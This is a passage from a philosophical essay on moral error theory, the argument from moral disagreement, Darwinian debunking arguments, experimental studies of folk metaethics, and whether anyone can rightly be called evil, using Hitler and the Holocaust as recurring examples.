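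The Moorean argument still has considerable force against Olson, whose main premise is itself an intuition, and a less common one. But it gives no special support to realism, because it implies only that one of the two premises is false, and that could be the premise that moral claims purport to be objective. Subjectivists, relativists and expressivists can all say that Hitler was evil. The argument also doesn't help with the other three claims, because nobody is entitled to be as sure that most people are bad as they can be that burning someone alive for light to read by is wrong.

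### Reasons for belief

Another objection is that the argument for the error theory would also rule out reasons for belief. If it is too strange that a child's danger could be a reason to grab her, it seems just as strange that a document could be a reason to believe what it records. We would then have no reason to believe that Treblinka existed or that the error theory is true. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends moral reasons by showing that reasons for belief are open to the same charge.

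Joyce can reply that reasons for action depend on our ends but reasons for belief do not. He argues that we should avoid murder only if doing so serves something we care about, but he need not say the same about believing the evidence. This reply requires a real difference between the two kinds of reason. Olson and Streumer cannot use it because they reject irreducible reasons of every kind.

Olson's best defence is that evidence can support a claim even if no one has an irreducible reason to believe it. Train timetables, testimony and mass graves make it practically certain that Treblinka existed, whether or not anyone is obliged to believe it. Likewise, an argument for the error theory could be sound even if there is no irreducible reason to accept it. Historians also have rules for weighing sources, and by those rules a Holocaust denier's beliefs are unjustified.

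But this is the sheepdog reply again. The denier might not care about historians' rules, and Olson can't say that the denier has an irreducible reason to follow them. If a standard people have adopted can make it true that the denier's belief is unjustified, it is hard to see why another such standard can't make it true that Hitler was evil. Olson would have to show that people mean more by ordinary moral claims than by ordinary claims about evidence. Perhaps they do, but most people would be surprised to hear that a denier who doesn't care about evidence has no reason to believe what it shows.

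Streumer accepts that there are no reasons for belief, and argues that as a result nobody can believe his theory:

1. Anyone who believes the theory believes that it implies there is no reason to believe it.
2. We cannot help believing what we think our own beliefs imply.
3. So anyone who believes the theory believes that there is no reason to believe it.
4. Nobody can hold a belief while thinking there is no reason for it.
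5. So nobody can believe the theory.

Streumer thinks we cannot believe his error theory, which covers all normative claims, and he regards this as an advantage. If we cannot believe the theory, our conviction that it must be false is no evidence against it. Sampson points out that this would explain why we don't accept the theory, but not why we are so sure that burning people alive is wrong, since we could suspend judgment about both. Streumer also thinks that people can believe an error theory limited to morality, so his explanation doesn't protect that theory. If the moral error theory is false because some act really is wrong, then Streumer's broader theory is false too.

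### What to do with the word "evil"

Anyone who accepts the error theory has to decide what to do with moral language. The thesis *Ethics Without Errors* calls this the "Now What?" Problem. Because error theorists hold that no answer is morally right, they can only ask which would best serve what people want.

Abolitionists would mostly stop using moral language, whereas evil-sceptics would give up only the word "evil". An abolitionist would tell children what Hitler did, how his victims suffered and how to stop such men, without calling him evil or his actions wrong. Moral language has done harm. The Nazis used it constantly, and Himmler's speech to the SS about decency shows how well it can reassure murderers. But it has also helped to turn people against slavery and torture, and it isn't obvious that they would have made the same sacrifices for what they saw as only a strong preference.

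Joyce is a fictionalist. He thinks we should go on talking as if some things were wrong without believing it, as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* calls this revolutionary fictionalism, because Joyce is proposing a change in how we use moral language, not describing how we already use it. Moral thoughts may help us resist temptation. Someone who tells herself that she simply must not cheat may resist better than someone who calculates the risks each time. But the fiction also has to work when doing the right thing requires sacrifice. A policeman ordered to shoot villagers might refuse if he believes that this is murder and utterly wrong, but if he thinks the wrongness is only a useful story, he may well set it aside.

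Conservationists such as Olson avoid this problem by recommending that people keep their moral beliefs, even though the beliefs are untrue. An error theorist would then accept the theory when doing philosophy and believe that Hitler was evil the rest of the time. People manage something similar with optical illusions and free will, but the policy is unstable for anyone who cares about the truth, because she may remember the theory when she needs to rely on a moral belief.

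Reformers would change what moral words mean, so that "evil" no longer implies anything about objective requirements. Calling Hitler evil might then mean that he violated standards we have chosen for good reasons of our own. The claim would be true, and people could sincerely believe it. But reformers would agree with subjectivists about nearly everything except what people meant before the reform. Mackie was relaxed about telling people that there are no objective values. On the last page of his book, he considers whether belief in them is a useful fiction that would be dangerous to expose, and calls this "disputable".

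If people judge the four claims by their usefulness, they might sensibly keep some and drop others. "Hitler was evil" is a short, memorable way to warn people about a particular kind of man. "Human beings are evil by nature" is a warning about everybody, and it could encourage cruelty, by making it seem inevitable, as easily as it could encourage vigilance.

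## What the origins and variety of moral judgment show

Besides the argument from queerness, Mackie made an argument from the variety of moral codes. People had noticed this variety long before him. *Styles of Moral Relativism* quotes a story by Herodotus in which Darius, king of Persia, asks some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers. They say that no amount would persuade them. Darius then asks some Callatiae, an Indian people who eat their dead parents, how much they would take to burn them, and they cry out in horror.

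Many people infer from such stories that there is no objective truth about right and wrong. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, explains why this doesn't follow. If the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we condemn it, this shows only that people have not always agreed about slavery. The Greeks may have been wrong. Mackie's own argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what explains the disagreement. In Enoch's version it has three steps:

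1. People disagree deeply about morality, both within societies and between them.
2. The best explanation is that their opinions reflect their ways of life, and not an objective moral reality that some of them see better than others.
3. So moral opinions do not reflect an objective moral reality.

Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He accepted that scientists disagree too, but he thought they did so because they were guessing from inadequate evidence.

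The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because there might still be moral facts that nobody detects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that people's way of life could explain their approval of monogamy whether or not monogamy was objectively good. But few realists would be satisfied with undetectable facts, because they would have to say that no one could tell whether Hitler was evil or a benefactor. Most look for a different explanation of moral disagreement.

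### Facts, interests and values

Much moral disagreement may be disagreement about facts. Two people may argue over the death penalty only because one thinks it prevents murders and the other doesn't. The Greeks and the Callatiae probably agreed that children should honour their dead parents, and may have differed only about what happens to the dead.

Some apparent moral disagreements between societies may not be real. According to one story, medieval samurai tested their swords by trying to cut a random passer-by in half. A relativist might infer that this was morally acceptable in medieval Japan. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams object that the passers-by are unlikely to have thought so. A practice can survive because its victims are too weak to stop it, so anyone who infers a society's values from its practices may mistake the views of the powerful for those of everyone.

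Enoch doubts that factual disagreement explains all moral disagreement. He thinks a Nazi would be very unlikely to come to believe in human rights just from learning about the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. Karl might know exactly what happened at Treblinka and still not care.

Some evidence of deep disagreement also comes from less extreme cases. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a culture of honour, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. John Doris and others argue that Northerners and Southerners might still disagree about such responses even if both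 groups knew all the facts and reasoned well. They admit that the case is tentative, since perhaps neither group has thought very systematically about honour.

Enoch's favourite explanation of moral disagreement is self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief, and that failing to do so is nearly as bad as murder. If they are right, it isn't surprising that hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people. Self-interest also explains why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where less is usually at stake. It also predicts which side people will take, since the slaveholding South defended slavery while the North condemned it, and the reverse would have been much more surprising.

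This is a good explanation of a lot of disagreement, and it applies to the claim that most people are morally bad. Most people's rejection of that claim is weak evidence against it, because nearly all of us would be among the accused. Their rejection isn't evidence for the claim either, since people also reject false accusations.

Self-interest explains less about disputes among moral philosophers, who have often thought about the arguments for decades and may have little to gain from either answer. Some realists reply that certain moral questions have no determinate answer. Enoch is suspicious of this reply. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, both sides are wrong to think the question has a definite answer, so the realist has to explain two errors instead of one. Derek Parfit suggested instead that it is too early to give up on agreement, because people have practised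 moral philosophy independently of religion for only a short time.

Even if there are moral truths, disagreement may prevent us from knowing some of them. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know a claim is true if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. By this test we can still know that Hitler was evil, because his remaining admirers are mostly people whose judgment we have independent reasons to distrust. It is much harder to know that most people are morally bad, because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about it, and many of them know the same history. If McGrath is right, a realist could think that there is an objective answer to whether most people are morally bad, and also that nobody currently knows it.

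The argument from disagreement therefore challenges realism but does not refute it. It also does little to help us choose among the alternatives to realism, because relativists, expressivists and error theorists can all accept Mackie's explanation of why people approve of monogamy.

### Sixty societies

How much people disagree about morality is partly an empirical question. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for what moral codes have in common. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating (which includes revenge), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

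To test this, they took a representative sample of 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and social norms from 603 sources published over about 300 years. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

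Of their 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he feared no one. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also respected property. The researchers conclude that Hume was right to think that some virtues are universal, and that John Locke was wrong to think that almost every virtue is despised in some society.

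The result of 961 out of 962 is impressive but less decisive than it looks. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence of approval, so a neutral description of who owned the land could apparently count in the theory's favour. Coverage was also uneven. They found approval of respect for property in 90 per cent of the societies and of helping relatives in 78 per cent, but of dividing disputed resources in only nine societies, or 15 per cent. The third reader also agreed least with the authors on this last category. Curry and colleagues reasonably reply that ethnographers may not have recorded every value. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the analysis to 256 societies by having a computer look for moral vocabulary, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

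The study could not measure how strongly people held these values or which took priority when they conflicted, and societies may differ most in these respects. In a comment published with the study, David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father, though both presumably valued family and property. Paul Bloom objects that the list leaves out the most basic wrong. People almost anywhere in the world, he says, would think it wrong to walk up to a stranger and punch him in the face, whatever they thought about cooperation.

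Curry and colleagues answer that people condemn harm in some contexts and not in others. They expect people to condemn assault, approve of punishment and regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If so, the universal values are mostly about how to treat one's own side. The researchers' list of ways to help one's group includes siding with it in disputes and going to war for it. The Nazis praised family, loyalty, courage and obedience, and Karl could approve of all seven kinds of behaviour. He and Anna disagree about whether people outside the group have any claim on those inside it, which the seven do not cover.

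So the study is evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing in common, but not against philosophical relativism, which is a view about what makes moral claims true and could be correct even if every society had the same code. The study also gives little support to realism, because people who face the same problems may arrive at the same attitudes without detecting any objective values. Hume, for example, traced universal virtues to shared human feelings.

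### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The values that people share look much like what natural selection would produce in a species that lives in groups. Sharon Street turned this observation into an argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People generally think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, that altruists deserve praise, and that they have reason to shun or punish anyone who deliberately harms them. Hardly anyone thinks that we should punish people for being generous. Street explains this pattern by noting that creatures with the opposite values would have left fewer descendants.

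She doesn't claim that people inherit moral opinions. In her view, natural selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these tendencies then influenced the opinions of creatures who could talk and reflect. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and women might not hold it against them. She calls the details speculative but thinks the outline is secure enough to support a dilemma:

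1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the objective moral truths or that it led us towards them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our moral judgments are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it led us towards the truths, this must be because knowing them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.
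5. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution is related to moral truth.

To illustrate the third step, Street imagines setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. You might get there, but only by luck. A realist may object that people can steer, since they reflect on their values and often change them. Street answers that we can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments. If evolution has distorted those as well, reflection can't reliably correct the distortion.

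In the fourth step, she compares moral truths with fires and predators. Our ancestors benefited from noticing things that could burn or eat them. It is less clear how they benefited from noticing an objective duty to feed their children, since parents who merely felt that they had to would have fed their children just as well. The simpler explanation, that the feeling itself was useful, also covers tendencies that we now reject. People are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which probably helped our ancestors direct their help towards relatives and people who would repay it. A realist can hardly say that we have this inclination because outsiders really matter less.

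Street concludes that realism is false, but she still thinks Hitler was depraved. If our values make this true, as she thinks, then it is no coincidence that our values and the moral truth agree. Her argument supports her constructivism, and it also helps subjectivists.

### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce's version, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), threatens moral beliefs more directly. Suppose you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. This does not show that he won. But if the pill is the only reason you believe it, you should stop being confident until you have looked at some evidence. Joyce thinks natural selection has had a similar effect on us:

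1. Our ancestors developed a tendency to make moral judgments because it helped them cooperate and resist temptation.
2. It would have helped them in this way whether or not any of the judgments were true.
3. We have no believable account of how moral facts could have influenced the process.
4. So, without independent evidence, our moral judgments are unjustified.

The third step is essential. We may also have evolved to do simple arithmetic because it was useful, but it was useful largely because the answers were right. Someone who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out needed to know that one was still inside. But Joyce thinks we can explain why moral judgments were useful without assuming that any of them are right.

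Even if Joyce's argument succeeds, it supports suspending judgment about whether Hitler was evil, not the error theorist's claim that he wasn't. Walsh, in *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, distinguishes this epistemological part of Joyce's case from a metaphysical part, which holds that nothing in nature could make categorical demands on us. Joyce needs something like the metaphysical part to reach error theory.

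Both arguments also depend on an account of prehistory. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, observes that debunkers have traditionally relied on an account of how our moral faculties might have arisen. That seems enough to raise a doubt, but if those faculties turned out to come mostly from culture or reasoning, the doubt would have to be about culture or reasoning instead.

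### Realist replies

Naturalists have a promising answer to Joyce's third step. If a person's badness consists partly in traits such as cruelty and treachery, our ancestors had good reason to detect it. The settlers of the Donner Party, for example, would have benefited from knowing in advance that Woodworth was no good. Marc Artiga likewise thinks that evolution might have led us to moral truths, and argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the three main objections to this idea all fail.

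Street replies that this only moves the problem. Even if evolution made us good at detecting treachery, the naturalist also believes that treachery is bad and weakness or foreignness is not. Evolution presumably influenced that belief too. If the naturalist says that our attitudes determine which traits count as bad, the problem disappears, but Street no longer counts the view as realism.

Enoch, who thinks that moral facts lie outside nature and cause nothing, needs a different reply. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that when two sets of facts match, it is usually because one causes or makes up the other, but a third factor may also explain the match. Two clocks can show the same time because the same person set them both. In Enoch's account, the third factor is survival, or whatever else evolution tends to promote. Natural selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped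 them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, their values were roughly right, even though no moral fact influenced them. Enoch (2010) calls this a pre-established harmony.

But Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of thing evolution would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. He can say that some circularity is unavoidable, since we can't show that our eyes are reliable without using our senses either. But Karl could defend his own values in the same way, by assuming that the triumph of the strong is good and adding that natural selection has fortunately taught him to value it. Since this defense works equally well for Anna and Karl, it doesn't give either of them much reassurance.

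Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid relying on such an assumption by considering what follows if pleasure is, roughly, usually good and pain usually bad, and what follows if this is false. If it is true, evolution has led us in about the right direction, because it made us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, we are so badly wrong about value that realists should accept scepticism anyway. He thinks Street's dilemma therefore gives realists no new reason to worry in either case. This seems too quick, because most of us did not seriously doubt that pain is bad until we were asked how we knew it.

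Some realists reply that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief, as *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes. Critics make the same kind of reply to error theorists, but here reasons for belief may differ from moral reasons in an important way. It is easy to see why creatures who believed what the evidence showed did better than those who did not, but realists still have to explain why moral truth was useful.

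### Does evolution favour the kinder verdict?

The general argument applies equally to judgments of good and evil, so a misanthrope cannot use it to dismiss human goodness and keep human evil. Street's list includes both our admiration for altruists and our readiness to shun people who harm us, and the evolutionary explanations of the two are equally good. If these explanations give us reason to doubt that Hitler was evil, they give us equal reason to doubt that the people who hid his victims were good.

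Our ancestors needed to know which of their neighbours they could trust, and a verdict that applied equally to all of them would not have helped. So we probably did not evolve to hold opinions about humanity as a whole. The claims that human beings are good and that they are evil are both more likely to come from applying standards that evolved for judging individuals to the whole species.

More specific biases might still affect the two verdicts differently. People tend to favour their own group, so we may judge our own species too leniently. Street mentions that we regard killing people as much more serious than killing animals, which is what we would expect of an evolved social species whether or not it was true. A misanthrope who condemns humanity for its treatment of animals could therefore argue that this belief, our main excuse, is suspect. But trusting a murderer can get you killed,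 while avoiding an honest stranger usually does you little harm, so we may be too quick to think badly of people we don't know. It is unclear which bias is stronger.

Evolution can also support the factual claims behind a verdict on human nature while weakening the standard used to reach it. If natural selection explains why people feel alarm for a child at the edge of a well, then Mencius was probably right that the feeling is natural. But natural selection may also explain why we approve of the feeling, which gives a realist reason to worry about how Mencius knew it was good. The same problem arises for Xunzi, because evolution could explain both why people compete for wealth and why they dislike the disorder that results.

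### Do people think morality is objective?

Mackie's first premise was that ordinary moral claims purport to be objective. If he was wrong, error theorists may be attributing to people a mistake they do not make. If people do treat morality as independent of everyone's attitudes, subjectivism is hard to defend as an account of what they already mean, though this is no objection to subjectivists who only want to reform moral language.

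In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested whether people treat moral statements as objective. They asked participants about statements concerning science, morality, social conventions and taste, then told them that somebody else disagreed with their answers. Participants had to say whether the other person was mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. They treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and as much more objective than statements about conventions or taste. But their answers varied a great deal with the moral topic. They were far more likely to think there was a correct answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday than about abortion.

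In a second paper, from 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people regard claims about bad acts as more objective than claims about good ones, and regard a claim as more objective when they think most others agree with it. If the same is true of claims about people, "Hitler was evil" should seem very objective, and "most people are morally decent" much less so.

Whether people think one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken also depends on who disagrees. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by, much like the samurai in the story. When two people from the participants' own culture disagreed about whether this was wrong, participants tended to say that one of them must be mistaken. They were less inclined to say so when one judge came from a very different culture, and even less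 inclined when that judge was an alien whose main goal was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright suspected that earlier studies had not offered people the right options. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they used questions designed to separate the main metaethical views, and most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and those of their culture. Pölzler, Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra later asked about moral progress, knowledge and error, and found that most people did not regard these as objective either, even in a sample of philosophers and philosophy students. This contrasts with the large share of professional philosophers who favour realism.

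The results conflict partly because the questions measure different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism cites Jeroen Hopster's complaint that many of these studies test for absolutism rather than objectivism. Consider the question of whether one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. Firth would answer yes, although his standard depends on an observer's attitudes, while someone who believes in objective duties for each caste might answer no. An expressivist like Blackburn will say that Karl is mistaken, and a realist may say that neither person need be mistaken because she imagines they are talking about different circumstances.

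Lance Bush and David Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, go further and argue that most participants do not interpret such questions as the researchers intend. This may best explain the conflicting results. Most people have never had to decide whether cruelty would still be wrong if everyone's attitudes changed, so it would be surprising if they all had a settled view that a questionnaire could reveal. Pölzler and Wright's more careful questions reduce the risk of misunderstanding but may lead people to form a theory while answering.

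An error theorist can reply that we should look at how people use moral language rather than at their theories about it. Native English speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state correctly. Similarly, someone might tell a researcher that morality is a matter of opinion and, an hour later, be outraged by a report of torture and insist that the torturers had no right to do it, whatever they believed. This reply seems fair, but it makes Mackie's premise harder to test, and it doesn't entitle him to assume that the outrage is more revealing than the answer given to the researcher.

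Perhaps people treat some moral claims as objective and others as matters of opinion. If error theory were true only of the first group, "Hitler was evil" would be untrue, because people who say it wrongly assume that it is objectively true. "Most people are morally bad" might still be true by the speaker's own standards. It would be odd if we could truly condemn most people but not Hitler, so anyone who accepts this mixed account has some reason to prefer Finlay's view that the assumption of objectivity is not part of what "evil" means.

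### Good deep down

Other psychologists have studied how people judge character. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone who changes for better or worse, such as a father who starts or stops looking after his children, and say whether the change reflects the person's true self. They tend to think that people who improve are becoming who they really are, and that people who get worse are departing from their true selves.

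In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) tested whether the belief that the true self is good was limited to optimists or Americans. Even American participants with a low opinion of people in general tended to hold this belief. The researchers then compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to think of themselves more in terms of their relationships, and found that the tendency was about equally strong in all four countries.

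These misanthropes need not have been contradicting themselves, because someone can think that most people behave badly and have bad characters but that there is something better underneath. Mencius and Augustine both thought roughly this, and Augustine believed that God had created human nature good. Still, the finding suggests that we should be careful with the claim that people are good deep down. If even people who dislike humanity are inclined to believe it, the inclination probably doesn't come from their experience of how people behave.

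How people identify someone's true self also matters. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants about a Christian man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction belonged to his true self. Participants seem to have decided what was good and then assigned it to his true self. If people generally do this, "people are good deep down" is close to true by definition, and reflects the speaker's values more than it describes human beings. Foot's critics similarly accused her of selecting the flattering facts about our species.

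None of this shows that the standard is subjective. The experiments show how people apply a standard, which is compatible with almost any view of where the standard comes from. A realist can say that people use their moral knowledge to identify the better part of someone, and are wrong only in assuming that the better part is the real one.

### Belief in pure evil

People differ more over whether some human beings are purely evil. In his 1997 book on evil, the psychologist Roy Baumeister described the "myth of pure evil", in which evildoers harm innocent people for pleasure, have always been that way and are nothing like us. Russell Webster and Donald Saucier developed a questionnaire to measure belief in such evildoers. *Angels and Demons Are Among Us* (2013) reports that people who believed more strongly in pure evil were more likely to support the death penalty and torture, and less likely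 to support rehabilitating criminals.

In a later experiment, Webster and Saucier asked people to recommend a punishment for a man who had confessed to murder. Some participants read that he had stereotypically evil traits, and others read a more ordinary description. Strong believers in pure evil favoured harsher punishment whichever description they read. They were also more inclined to see him as a kind of demon and to want retribution.

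The experiment doesn't show that nobody is purely evil, or that the belief makes people harsh. People who already want severe punishments may find the belief attractive because it justifies those punishments. But the experiment does affect how much weight we should give a confident verdict. When strong believers condemn an ordinary murderer about as severely as a sadistic one, we can infer little from their severity about which of the two they are judging. Anna's verdict on Hitler is better supported than theirs if she reached it by learning what he did and why, and would have judged a lesser criminal differently.

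## Whether anyone is an evil person

Probably nobody fits the description in Baumeister's myth of pure evil. Evil-sceptics go further and doubt that any description of an evil person is both true of someone and worth a special word. They aren't error theorists about morality in general, so they can agree with nearly everything Anna thinks about Hitler and still object to her calling him evil.

### Monsters and explanations

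Some sceptics think the word "evil" belongs to a world of devils and demons. Wilby (2022), in *The Thin Moral Concept of Evil*, notes that its use declined from the seventeenth century, as did belief in magic. But Chignell (2019), in his *Introduction* to a history of the concept, points out that German speakers who gave up *das Übel* soon adopted *das Böse*. The decline of one word is therefore poor evidence that people no longer need the idea. An atheist can also call a torturer evil without blaming a demon. Claudia Card and Eve Garrard reply to the sceptics that there is a secular concept of evil, whatever its origins.

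Phillip Cole, a leading contemporary sceptic, thinks the demon has survived as the monster in a story. The monster is there to get in the hero's way, so it needs no history or motive, and nobody can reason with it. Cole argues that newspapers and politicians turn real people into such monsters. In *Deliver us from Evil* (2019), he says he began his research convinced that human beings could make others suffer purely for the sake of it. After studying torturers, child murderers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he could make no sense of the idea.

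Hume also doubted that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" exists in anyone. If an evil person must have such malice, with no better motives mixed in, there are probably no evil people. But this is a very strict requirement. The philosopher Luke Russell objects that on such a view, a man who reluctantly tortured an innocent person, only to get something he wanted, would not have done evil. Someone can also be extremely bad without being bad in every way. It would be strange to conclude that Hitler wasn't evil because he was fond of his dog.

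The sceptics have a better complaint, which is that calling people evil doesn't explain what they did. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, tortured and killed a two-year-old, James Bulger. Other boys with similar genes and upbringings do little harm, so people want to know what made these two different. Cole thinks people say "evil" because they have run out of explanations, and that the word only labels what they can't explain. The historian Inga Clendinnen complained in *Reading the Holocaust* (1999) that calling the perpetrators evil puts them beyond analysis. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network's *Bibliography*, she was answering scholars who thought it morally dangerous to engage with the killers' point of view, and she insisted that understanding the killers did not mean condoning what they did.

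Garrard argues that calling an act evil partly explains it. Suppose a man lets a child drown in a shallow pond because he doesn't want to dirty his clothes. The child's need is so urgent that his clothes should not count at all, yet he gives her need no weight. Garrard thinks that in every evil act the agent is blind in this way to a reason that should have kept him from giving any weight to the reasons he acts on, and that this blindness helps explain the act. Critics object that, on this account, a man who felt a slight urge to save the child but still let her drown to keep his clothes clean would not have done evil.

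Cole's own objection is that the explanation comes entirely from the blindness, and the word "evil" adds nothing to it. Sturgeon's critics said much the same about Hitler's depravity. Cole seems to be right about Garrard's account, but this matters less than he thinks, because courts need the word "guilty" even though it doesn't explain why anyone committed a crime.

Cole (2013), in *Speak no Evil?*, comes close to accepting this. In his view, Jews who suffered under the Nazis and call their persecutors evil have identified an important moral truth, and they go wrong only if they think they have also understood those persecutors. If so, "Hitler was evil" can be true even though it is a bad explanation of what he did.

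Garrard and David McNaughton also object that Cole's view makes moral horror a mistake. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they propose that evil acts are those that warrant such horror, but don't try to say which features of the acts warrant it. Cole replies that terrible suffering and its causes are horrifying enough without a theory of evil agents. He cites the journalist Adam Hochschild, who met former fighters in the Congo and saw nobody who looked capable of the atrocities he was reporting. Hochschild blamed greed, fear, demagogues and the sight of everyone else doing the same. This explanation is sensible, but people feel a different kind of horror at a soldier who mutilates someone than at an earthquake that causes the same injuries, and Cole needs to say more about the difference.

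### Is the word too dangerous to use?

Friedrich Nietzsche thought the concept of evil was bad for people. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he contrasts "bad", which confident aristocrats applied to those they looked down on, with "evil", which the weak invented to take revenge on the strong. He says that lambs naturally dislike birds of prey, but that this is no reason to blame the birds for eating lambs. He also thought that people who judge by good and evil come to value relief from suffering above creative achievement.

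Card answers that someone who calls her oppressor evil may have recognised that he is treating her unjustly. This seems right, since resentment can make people notice real wrongs as well as imagine false ones. Card also suspects that sceptics ask about other people's motives because preventing atrocities is more daunting. But bad motives among accusers or sceptics wouldn't show whether anyone is evil.

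Recent sceptics worry more about what happens to the accused. Australian Book Review describes Clendinnen's fear that talk of evil stops us from identifying the social and historical causes of extreme wrongdoing. Chignell discusses the philosopher Karl Jaspers's worry, raised in letters to Hannah Arendt in the 1940s, that making perpetrators exotic makes it harder to condemn them morally. Cole adds that leaders who portray an enemy as evil see no point in negotiating and can only try to destroy him.

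Card replies that if the risk of abuse were enough reason to drop a concept, we would have to drop "right" and "wrong" as well. A sceptic can answer that "evil" carries a special risk, because it is the harshest condemnation and some people take it to mean that the accused is beyond reform. Russell himself says that evil persons are "write offs" for practical purposes. Matthew Kramer goes much further, arguing that keeping the very worst offenders alive taints a community, which therefore has a duty to execute them. Carol Steiker, a former public defender, doubts that Kramer can draw a clear enough line between these offenders and others who do evil, or that anyone could reliably tell who had crossed it.

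These are good reasons to be careful about what we do to people we call evil. They don't show that nobody is evil, because a true accusation can be dangerous. Some of the danger also comes from ideas added to the accusation, such as that evil people cannot change, and a defender of the concept can reject those ideas.

### Wilby's thin concept

Wilby thinks the sceptics have mistaken such additions for the concept itself. "Cruel" and "selfish" describe a person's motives, but on his view "evil" is as thin as "bad" and merely marks the extreme, so it doesn't imply demons, pure malice or any particular psychology. He gives the analogy of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man is talking about the same disease as his doctor but is mistaken about it. Similarly, someone who thinks evil people are possessed may just be wrong about evil.

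Wilby also argues from grammar that "evil" must be an extreme form of "bad", as "huge" is of "big", because we say "absolutely evil" rather than "very evil". This evidence is weak, because people do say "very evil". Even Marcus Singer, who reserves the word for the worst people and acts, writes of degrees of evil.

Defining the extreme is a more serious problem. If evil people were just the worst people around, even a village of saints would contain some. Wilby avoids this by placing evil beyond the scale of ordinary wrongdoing. You might doubt that a friend will turn up, but if she did turn up and you wondered whether she was a hologram, that doubt would threaten your trust in everything else. He thinks evil acts threaten morality in a similar way, because no recognisable moral system could survive if they became normal. But this makes the concept of evil thicker than he says, since whether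 an act would have that effect is partly a question of fact.

Wilby admits that slaveholders might have thought that Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, was evil in this sense. He replies that people can misuse "bad" in the same way, and that almost every culture would put extreme cruelty at the far end of the scale.

Wilby also argues that a purely evaluative concept cannot be in error, because it doesn't purport to describe anything. An expressivist could accept this, but a global error theorist would not, since she thinks that nothing is wrong and "wrong" is also a purely evaluative concept. Wilby still has a good answer to people who want to drop only the word "evil". If they call some people bad, they need a reason to deny that anyone is bad enough to be evil.

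### Three difficult cases

Doing something evil may not be enough to make a person evil. Singer holds that an evil act requires an evil motive, but that to judge the person we have to consider a whole life. Daniel Haybron thinks that most evil acts are not done by evil people. Hannah Arendt said something similar about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She found him "terrifyingly normal" and attributed his crimes to thoughtlessness. Singer denies that anyone can do evil through thoughtlessness, but by that he seems to mean failing to foresee the harm, and Eichmann knew where the trains were going.

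The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares accounts of what an evil person is. John Kekes defines an evil person as a regular source of evil acts. Colin McGinn thinks an evil character takes pleasure in other people's pain and is pained by their pleasure. Todd Calder thinks being regularly prone to want serious harm to others for the sake of something that isn't worth it is enough to make someone evil. Most philosophers who write on the subject ask what a person is disposed to do, feel or want, rather than how often he does so.

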